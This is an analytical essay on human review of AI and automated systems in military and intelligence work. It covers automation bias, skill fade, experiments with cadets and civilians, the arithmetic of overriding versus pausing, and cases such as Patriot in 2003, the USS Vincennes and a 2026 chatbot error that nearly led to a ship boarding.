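People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated factories and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) drew on Mackworth's (1950) vigilance experiments. Even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must watch for unlikely faults, but saw that operators might not notice if the alarms themselves failed, because people don't monitor a system effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time.

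Factories had tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A form that makes an analyst tick "reviewed" beside each target could easily fail in the same way. Strauch, in a much later article also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later caused accidents, and considers those problems still unresolved.

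If software errs in 5% of cases, an analyst who reviews 50 outputs a day will encounter two or three errors daily. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, the analyst will encounter about one error every 20 working days. After a month of correct outputs, it takes some effort to read the next one as if it might be wrong. The analyst also gets little practice recognising this software's mistakes. A missed error usually produces no signal at the time, so it looks to the analyst like another correct output.

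Even a reviewer who never became tired or bored might check a reliable system less. Suppose the reviewer doubts 80% of faulty reports and 5% of sound ones. If the software gets 5% of reports wrong, about 46% of those doubts will be justified. If it gets 1% wrong, only about 14% will be. The reviewer is as perceptive as before but now has to investigate about seven doubts to find one error. After enough fruitless investigations, and perhaps some teasing from colleagues, the reviewer may reasonably start to let doubts go, including some about reports that are wrong.

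### Skills fade without practice

A reviewer can look carefully and still miss an error if reviewing has replaced the work that taught them what to look for. Bainbridge saw this in factories. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may therefore have become inexperienced. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

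Operators who ran a plant by hand also kept a mental picture of its current state. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An analyst who plots a port's traffic every morning presumably gains something similar, and may notice when a tanker is in an odd place. If software plots the traffic and the analyst approves the map, the analyst no longer knows what a normal morning looks like and will notice the tanker only if its position stands out without that knowledge.

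Bainbridge also worried that the automated systems of 1983 depended on supervisors who had once done the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Imagery analysts who join an agency after software has taken over the first look at images could similarly lack manual skills. Classroom teaching can't fully replace experience of doing the work, because people understand and remember little of what they are taught unless they practice it.

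The best recent evidence comes from medicine. One study found that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI in the three months after they began working with AI support, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The loss is modest, but three months is a short time, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue or level off. The report also cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who dislike checking things may use AI more.

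Loss of skill also weakens the case for having a reviewer who is less accurate than the software. Such a reviewer is useful only if the two make different mistakes, and someone who has learned a region mainly by reading the software's conclusions may well repeat the software's mistakes.

### Fluent text looks checked

Until recently, a clear and well-organised intelligence report was some evidence that a person had spent hours on it and had probably noticed any glaring problem. A chatbot writes equally smooth prose whether or not its claims are true. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, and that this makes automation bias the greater concern. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems to fail obviously, because factory controls could hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it was too late for anyone to regain control.

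Nobody seems to have measured how much fluency alone reduces checking in intelligence work, but some experiments with recent AI tools are relevant. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. The difference in effort is much larger with a chatbot's draft, because accepting a false sentence takes no effort, while correcting it may mean finding the original intercept and rewriting the paragraph.

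In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the opinions in the chatbot's suggestions. An analyst who drafts a report with a chatbot is supposed to review the draft against their own view, but the draft may already have changed that view.

Explanations don't necessarily help either. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, despite being told that it had made twice as many errors as they had. The explanation apparently made the mistakes seem understandable, and so less worrying. Chatbots readily explain their answers, and the explanation for a wrong answer can be as fluent as the explanation for a right one.

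### Weak and strong automation bias

The causes so far lead to two different failures. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak if the person never looks at the available evidence that contradicts the software, and strong if the person looks at it and follows the software anyway. If software marks a fuel lorry as a missile launcher, an analyst with weak automation bias doesn't open the second photograph that would expose the mistake. An analyst with strong automation bias opens it, sees a lorry, and still reports a launcher because the software is usually right.

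Wandering attention mostly produces the weak kind of automation bias, which overlaps heavily with complacency. In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. When the system gave wrong advice in simple cases, the students made 33.3% more errors of omission and 65.8% more errors of commission than with no advice. This was partly because they looked at less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

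People whose skills have faded, or whose doubts about a system have too often proved baseless, could start to accept its answer over their own, though there is less evidence for this. In 2025, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own estimate for the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

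Labelling advice as AI-generated can be enough to change people's decisions. Klingbeil and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a game in which players used a partner's past choices to judge whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% chose to cooperate themselves, but 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

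Following the software against one's own judgment is not obviously a bias. A pathologist who feels unsure and knows that the software has a good record may be right to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but accepts its score for such an applicant because it has generally been accurate.

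The reply works well for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, but less well for the pathologists, who could not tell in advance which switches would help. Their switches did more harm than good overall, but if each switch were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur about one time in three. Strong automation bias probably exists, but it is hard to measure because sensible trust and biased trust can look the same until the answer is known.

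Some failures look like automation bias but have other causes. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which the reviewer had no practical access to contrary evidence or had an unreasonable workload. If a commander allows an analyst a few seconds per target, the commander's arrangements are at fault. People may also protect themselves by following software they don't trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted the reliability of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk.

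Expertise only partly protects people from over-relying on automation. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire and had an automated checklist recommend shutting down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. In a later experiment by the same group, experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms at every level of experience, and the least experienced followed it most.

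In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to too much trust. They found more bias when software recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. Maven and similar systems increasingly do both.

### Distrust after a visible mistake

In many cases, a simpler cause of algorithm aversion is that people have seen the system fail. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people avoided an algorithm's advice after seeing it make errors, even when it plainly outperformed human judgment. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

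This is consistent with the evidence on complacency. An error lowers people's trust only if they notice it, and then sometimes by too much. A system with rare and plausible errors will therefore tend to earn more trust than it deserves. An equally accurate system that makes silly mistakes may earn less.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Most of these experiments involved pilots, clinicians or students. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults on a national security task, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

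Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features partly or wholly hidden. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and they chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. Participants in a control condition received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

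Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from it. They combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated how often people at each level changed their answer. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts are more selective.

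The curve is plausible, but its right-hand end is based on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The highest and lowest estimates also differ by only nine percentage points.

Other results concern reputation and self-confidence. People changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. But for AI advice, this description made much difference only to people who already trusted AI more than average. People who had done well in the practice rounds relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers after its advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

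Since the advice was as likely to be right as wrong, switching could improve an answer or spoil it. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is nearly guessing has a good reason to switch when a well-tested system disagrees. The curve therefore shows who follows AI advice more readily, but it is less clear how much of that was automation bias.

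### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time they counted mistakes. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 took part for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

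The study measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only in trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. It counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
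| Trials in which the AI contradicted the participant | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted probability of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (the 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians). What the researchers said about the adviser also affected the cadets more. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference for the civilians.

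Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to show less algorithm aversion too, but both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate. The figure of roughly 45% understates how often people did this when the AI was right, because the total includes trials with wrong advice. If the cadets' 20 cases of automation bias were 8.3% of their trials with wrong advice, there were about 240 such trials. That leaves about 275 in which the AI was right, and the cadets kept their own wrong answer in 229 of them, or 83%. The same calculation gives 89% for the civilians. These are rough estimates because the automation bias rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are adjusted, but ignoring good advice was clearly the more common mistake in both groups.

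People may keep an answer because they are confident in it or don't want to reconsider, not only because they distrust AI, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate these reasons. The AI was also designed to be right only about half the time, so a participant who had known its accuracy would have had little reason to defer to it.

The comparison between the groups has weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots became widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. The first point is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept because, by Bengio and colleagues' count, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. The cadets also all attended one American institution, while the civilians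 came from nine countries, and the list of adjustments doesn't include nationality.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and decision-making, which may be why they did better. But the experiment didn't compare cadets before and after their training, so it can't rule out that West Point attracts people who are harder to sway. The cadets were more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

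### What senior officers say about trust

Cadets will be junior officers first, and the people who approve targets or advise ministers are usually much older. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. These descriptions were of AI for strategic decisions, and they varied in how the military would use it, what results it would produce and who would oversee it.

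The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes these findings as evidence against earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), a commentary on research of this kind, also reported that US service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary.

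The survey shows that senior officers have sensible views about when to trust AI, but it didn't measure how they behave when using it, because none of them had to check anything. A driver who says that motorists should keep their eyes on the road may still read emails once the car has driven itself smoothly for a month. Lushenko's discussion also suggests that some people trust a system because they see colleagues or commanders using it, so an officer who is sceptical in a college survey may be less so on a staff where everyone else relies on Maven.

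### Complacency over months of use

None of the three national security experiments tested what happens after a long period of success. Horowitz and Kahn, and later Kahn and colleagues, told participants in a sentence how well tested the adviser was. The participants never saw it give hundreds of correct answers, and they got no feedback on their own answers after the practice rounds. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas complacency in the 1993 flight simulation appeared only after about 20 minutes.

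The order of events also made complacency unlikely. Every participant had to study the aircraft and commit to an answer before seeing any advice, so nobody could skip the checking. Participants who then followed wrong advice did so after at least looking at the contrary evidence, which is the strong form of automation bias. Reviewers in a real unit often see the software's answer first and can approve it without forming their own view. The low rate among cadets is therefore weak evidence about how often such reviewers would do that.

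The study did not test errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues note, because the adviser never failed to give a recommendation when one was needed. Many units use software to select which images a person sees, so an analyst may never see a launcher that the software fails to mark. Scepticism about the software's recommendations does not help in such cases, because there is no recommendation to question.

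The evidence that soldiers become complacent therefore comes largely from studies of pilots, drivers, clinicians and laboratory volunteers. It is still fairly strong, because complacency arises from ordinary features of attention and memory that military training is unlikely to remove. But soldiers drill for rare events more than people in most professions do, which could slow the decline in checking. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. That would be useful, but a 12-minute survey would still reveal little about how closely an analyst checks a system in the sixth month of using it without noticing a mistake.

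## When a human reviewer improves a decision and when the reviewer makes it worse

A reviewer who stays alert for months can still make decisions worse. Because a good system produces far more correct outputs than errors, a reviewer who catches most of the errors may reject an even larger number of correct outputs. Whether review helps depends on what information the reviewer has that the system lacks, and on what happens when the reviewer objects.

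### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer may have evidence that the system lacks. Suppose software concludes from satellite images and past voyages that a ship is carrying missile parts, but an analyst has read a cable from an attaché who watched the same ship load cement. The analyst can correct the software without being skilled at reading images.

People also bring political and legal context. Boarding the ship might be lawful but foolish on the day before a summit with the country whose flag it flies. Accuracy scores don't measure this judgment, because the software can be right about the cargo while the boarding is still a mistake. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a related argument in *We Shot the Wrong People*. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour and setting.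 Ramos doubts that more data and computing power will give machines this judgment. That may be too pessimistic, but people can rarely confirm afterwards what someone intended, so it would be hard to build a record that justifies trusting a machine to judge intent.

A reviewer with the authority to stop an action can also prevent a disaster that the designers didn't foresee. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's warning of an American missile attack in 1983. A reviewer who spots an error but lacks that authority can do much less. An analyst who can only add a comment to the file, for example, may watch a mistaken strike go ahead.

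Finally, when a human decides to use force, others can hold that person accountable. In 2009, Ramos's radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, so Ramos authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Accountability didn't prevent the error, and Ramos thinks AI might have, by flagging contradictions among the reports. But because a person had made the decision, superiors could question, retrain or remove him.

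The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly imagine a machine deciding to kill as a person would. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the moral concern holds even if machines don't decide this way, because a machine still takes over a role that used to rest on human judgment.

Holding someone accountable makes sense only if they could have changed the outcome. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a decision-maker becomes a supervisor as software does more of the filtering and ranking beforehand. Authority then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who was responsible. A monograph on autonomous weapons from the US Army War College Press (2026) therefore urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement, instead of focusing too narrowly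 on what an operator can do once the weapon is active.

### The case against human review

People are slow, they tire, and they reject good advice. The West Point cadets, for example, mostly kept their wrong answers when a correct AI disagreed with them. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, go further and argue that pairing people with AI will almost certainly fail in high-intensity war, even if people have some advantages as decision-makers.

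They argue that masses of sensors and drones will require decisions faster than any staff can make them, and that the staff won't be able to slow the pace. Asking for help won't work when everyone needs help, and giving up is alien to military culture, so people will improvise. They may approve many recommendations at once, accept recommendations without the required checks, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Each of these clears the backlog but leaves humans only nominally in control. Delays also compound, because a late decision makes the ones that depend on it out of date.

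Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people could make more compassionate choices than a person who uses AI only for decision support. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm, not an analyst, had selected them. Targeting staff who work from a machine's list might react the same way. Deptula similarly argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons used by experienced operators could make the use of force more ethical.

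The idea that an AI could be more humane than a person deserves to be taken seriously, because frightened people under fire do terrible things and software has no life of its own to defend. But judging job applicants is different from selecting military targets, and the humane AI is hypothetical. Someone would have to specify how it should weigh civilian lives against military gains, then show that it did so in conditions nobody had tested.

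The argument from queues is strongest when decisions must be made in seconds. A staff deciding whether to board a ship two days from port does not face a fast-moving queue, and much national security analysis is closer to the ship case.

Another objection is that human review legitimizes bad systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws and proposed laws, that call for people to oversee software in settings such as courts and welfare offices. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes faulty systems easier to adopt and lets vendors and agencies blame junior staff.

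The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the people who built or bought the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect its passengers.

Green's evidence comes from civilian government and predates modern chatbots, but the point about incentives also applies to national security. A commander who can say that a human approved every target has less reason to find out how often the software is wrong. Green still wants people involved in decisions, but would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

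### How overriding can add errors

Consider a model that classifies 10,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer objects to 70% of the model's errors and to 10% of its correct answers.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Reviewer agrees | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

This reviewer is fairly perceptive, but only 140 of the 1,120 objections (12.5%) are right. If the unit replaces the model's answer whenever the reviewer objects, it corrects 140 errors and creates 980 new ones. That leaves 1,040 wrong answers and raises the error rate from 2% to 10.4%.

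Write e for the model's error rate, c for the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f for the share of its correct answers to which the reviewer objects. With overriding, the error rate becomes

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means that more than half of their objections must be right. To improve on this model, a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors could object to at most 1.4% of its correct answers. The original reviewer would improve the results of a model only if it errs in more than 12.5% of cases. A unit that upgrades its software can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before.

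In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a person working with an AI that is more accurate than they are. They prove that if any answer the two agree on is final, together they are more accurate than either alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are correct.

### Pausing instead of overriding

The same reviewer can be valuable if an objection merely holds up the action until more evidence arrives. If that evidence is always conclusive, the three policies compare like this:

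| What an objection does | Wrong final answers | Delays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 0 |
| Replaces the model's answer | 1,040 | 0 |
| Pauses the action | 60 | 1,120 |

Suppose all of these vehicles are proposed targets, so every uncorrected error leads to a wrongful strike. The unit then pauses eight times for each wrongful strike it prevents, and pausing is worthwhile if such a strike does more harm than eight delays. If the new evidence exposes only half the errors, the unit pauses 16 times per strike prevented. Most people would accept 16 half-hour delays to avoid killing a family in a civilian lorry.

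Some delays have worse consequences than a lost half hour, though. If one in ten correctly identified targets escapes during a pause, the unit loses 98 targets to prevent 140 wrongful strikes. A commander might accept that for supply lorries but not for missiles about to hit a city.

The pause must also give the reviewer time to get new information, for example from another satellite pass, a drone flight or a call to someone near the site. If the reviewer only looks at the same image for longer, the pause will probably achieve very little.

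### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments on this question compare a person using AI with the person alone, and also with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. People often confuse the two comparisons, but the second is the one that matters when deciding whether to add a reviewer to an accurate system.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their 2024 meta-analysis. Both analyses report Hedges' g, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations.

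| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually make better decisions with AI than without it, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of them is better alone. The two analyses agree on this despite sharing almost no studies, which makes the finding more convincing. In the new analysis, the comparison with the better of the two is much less certain than the comparison with people alone, because only 171 of its results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small human checks on their work.

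The average combines two opposite results. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 data showed a gain of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed follow the same pattern. In these studies, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

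| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

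The AI made clinicians more accurate in all seven studies, but clinicians using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone only in the three studies where clinicians were already slightly better than it. In the other four, a hospital that cared only about average accuracy should have used the AI's answer. Five of the seven studies, including all four of these, used simulated AI, so the results are better evidence about how people handle advice than about any particular product.

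Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different problem, at least for the bowel videos. The clinicians kept their own answer in 70% of their disagreements with the AI, but they mostly overrode it in the wrong cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. They also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, which seems at odds with the older finding that explanations can make people trust a bad aid. Both findings are associations across very different experiments, so they don't show that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement.

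In the averages, a needless delay and a wrongful strike also count much like any other loss of performance. A reviewer who only pauses actions could lower a unit's average score and still be worth having, if the errors prevented are the ones that kill people.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles and guides interceptors towards them. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it identifies a threat and a person must order the shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people.

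In at least one of these incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a track the system had misidentified. A human in the loop therefore made no difference. The crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software that didn't suit the mission.

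The Army had good reason to value speed, because a ballistic missile leaves only moments to respond. But training a crew to confirm at once removes the main benefit of having one. In terms of the calculation above, the crews raised few false objections, but their catch rate was close to zero when it mattered.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

Kahn and colleagues present the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as the reverse case, in which the crew overlooked a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. But in his endorsement of the findings of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. It supplied accurate data on height, speed and identification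 signals, and people had to interpret that data.

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, 27 minutes late and flew towards the Vincennes while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew had received intelligence warnings about F-14 fighters at the same airfield. Early in the flight, one console briefly registered a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the instrument aimed at the airfield, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the label remained although the code never reappeared. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the label.

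Later accounts differ on whether any console showed a Mode II signal. Snopes writes that none did. The ship's data tapes show only the airliner's Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use, but investigators accepted that the momentary Mode II reading had occurred.

Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would suggest an attack. The pause was sensible, but it didn't produce better evidence. With the aircraft closing at five or six miles a minute, a crew member began to report, eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same altitude figures in front of him, but passed the report on without looking at them. He testified that he had no reason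 to doubt his colleagues. The large screen Rogers was using couldn't show current altitude. Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft, which was still climbing when the missiles hit it.

Of the two senior reviewers, Crowe thought the false report was unlikely to have settled the issue, while General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their agreement added no evidence.

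Software might not have made a better decision. Ramos counts the sky among the orderly settings where autonomous weapons may work, but Patriot and Vincennes both shot down the wrong aircraft there. An automated Vincennes might also have shot down Flight 655. Standing orders told ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and software that followed those orders would have started with the same label. Checking the aircraft's altitude, which the ship's computers already had, would have corrected the report that it was diving.

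The aftermath also complicates the argument from accountability. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first wrongly told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the sailors and not on Aegis, much as Elish's idea would predict. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline, and that the defense secretary even told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. Officials did promise to modify the displays. Because people had made the decision, investigators could question them and learn from their mistakes, but most people mean more than that by holding someone responsible for 290 deaths.

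### Approval in name only

The best-known claim that human approval had become a formality concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that as many as 10% were wrong. Hill and Gerras quote one user who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another intelligence officer described a further 36,000 targets waiting. One person could approve all of those in 200 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,000 hours to spend half an hour on each.

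The Israeli military disputed these reports in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since hurried officers may skip an examination that the rules require. The published claims rest largely on anonymous testimony, and outsiders don't have the records that could settle this, such as how long reviewers spent on each target and what share they rejected.

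If the 10% error rate is roughly right, a proper check would have been well worth the time. The reviewer in the earlier example, who objects to 70% of errors and 10% of correct answers, would be right in 44% of those objections. The unit would pause two or three times for each error caught. A reviewer who approves everything in 20 seconds catches no errors, but still allows the military to say that a human made the decision.

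### Which arrangement suits which task

A person who sees an incoming missile on a screen for a few seconds can't gather new evidence and can hardly do more than guess. People are more useful beforehand, deciding where the system may fire automatically and which air routes it must leave alone. The US Army War College Press monograph argues that policy should recognise this kind of earlier judgment.

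When software has proved more accurate than the staff at a frequent, low-stakes task such as sorting port notices, its decision should usually be final, because a reviewer who overrides it will probably make the results worse.

A person should judge whether a rival intends to attack, as CSET advises, but the software can still find documents and suggest explanations.

When software identifies a building to strike or a ship to board, it may recognise the object better than the reviewer can, but an error could be disastrous and there may be time to check. The reviewer should be able to stop the action and ask for separate evidence, but shouldn't replace the software's identification with a hunch. Analysts can compare the identification with other sources while lawyers and commanders decide whether the action is lawful and wise, so that people spend less time trying to identify objects themselves.

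The right arrangement for human review can change when the software changes. If a model's error rate falls from 15% to 2%, a reviewer whose overrides used to improve decisions may start to make them worse. A unit won't notice this unless it records how many of the reviewer's objections turn out to be right.

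## How one false finding spreads through an intelligence system

When a reviewer misses an error, the finding goes into a report, and most readers can't see the evidence behind it. They may summarise the finding for others, enter it in a database or plan an operation around it. In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo reached a boarding party before anyone examined it properly.

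### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs US special forces in the Pacific region, was working with intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, where the United States was at war with Iran. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence", according to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). In other words, it combined public information with intercepted communications or other electronic signals. It then wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

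The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The report circulated within the military, and commanders who believed it began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

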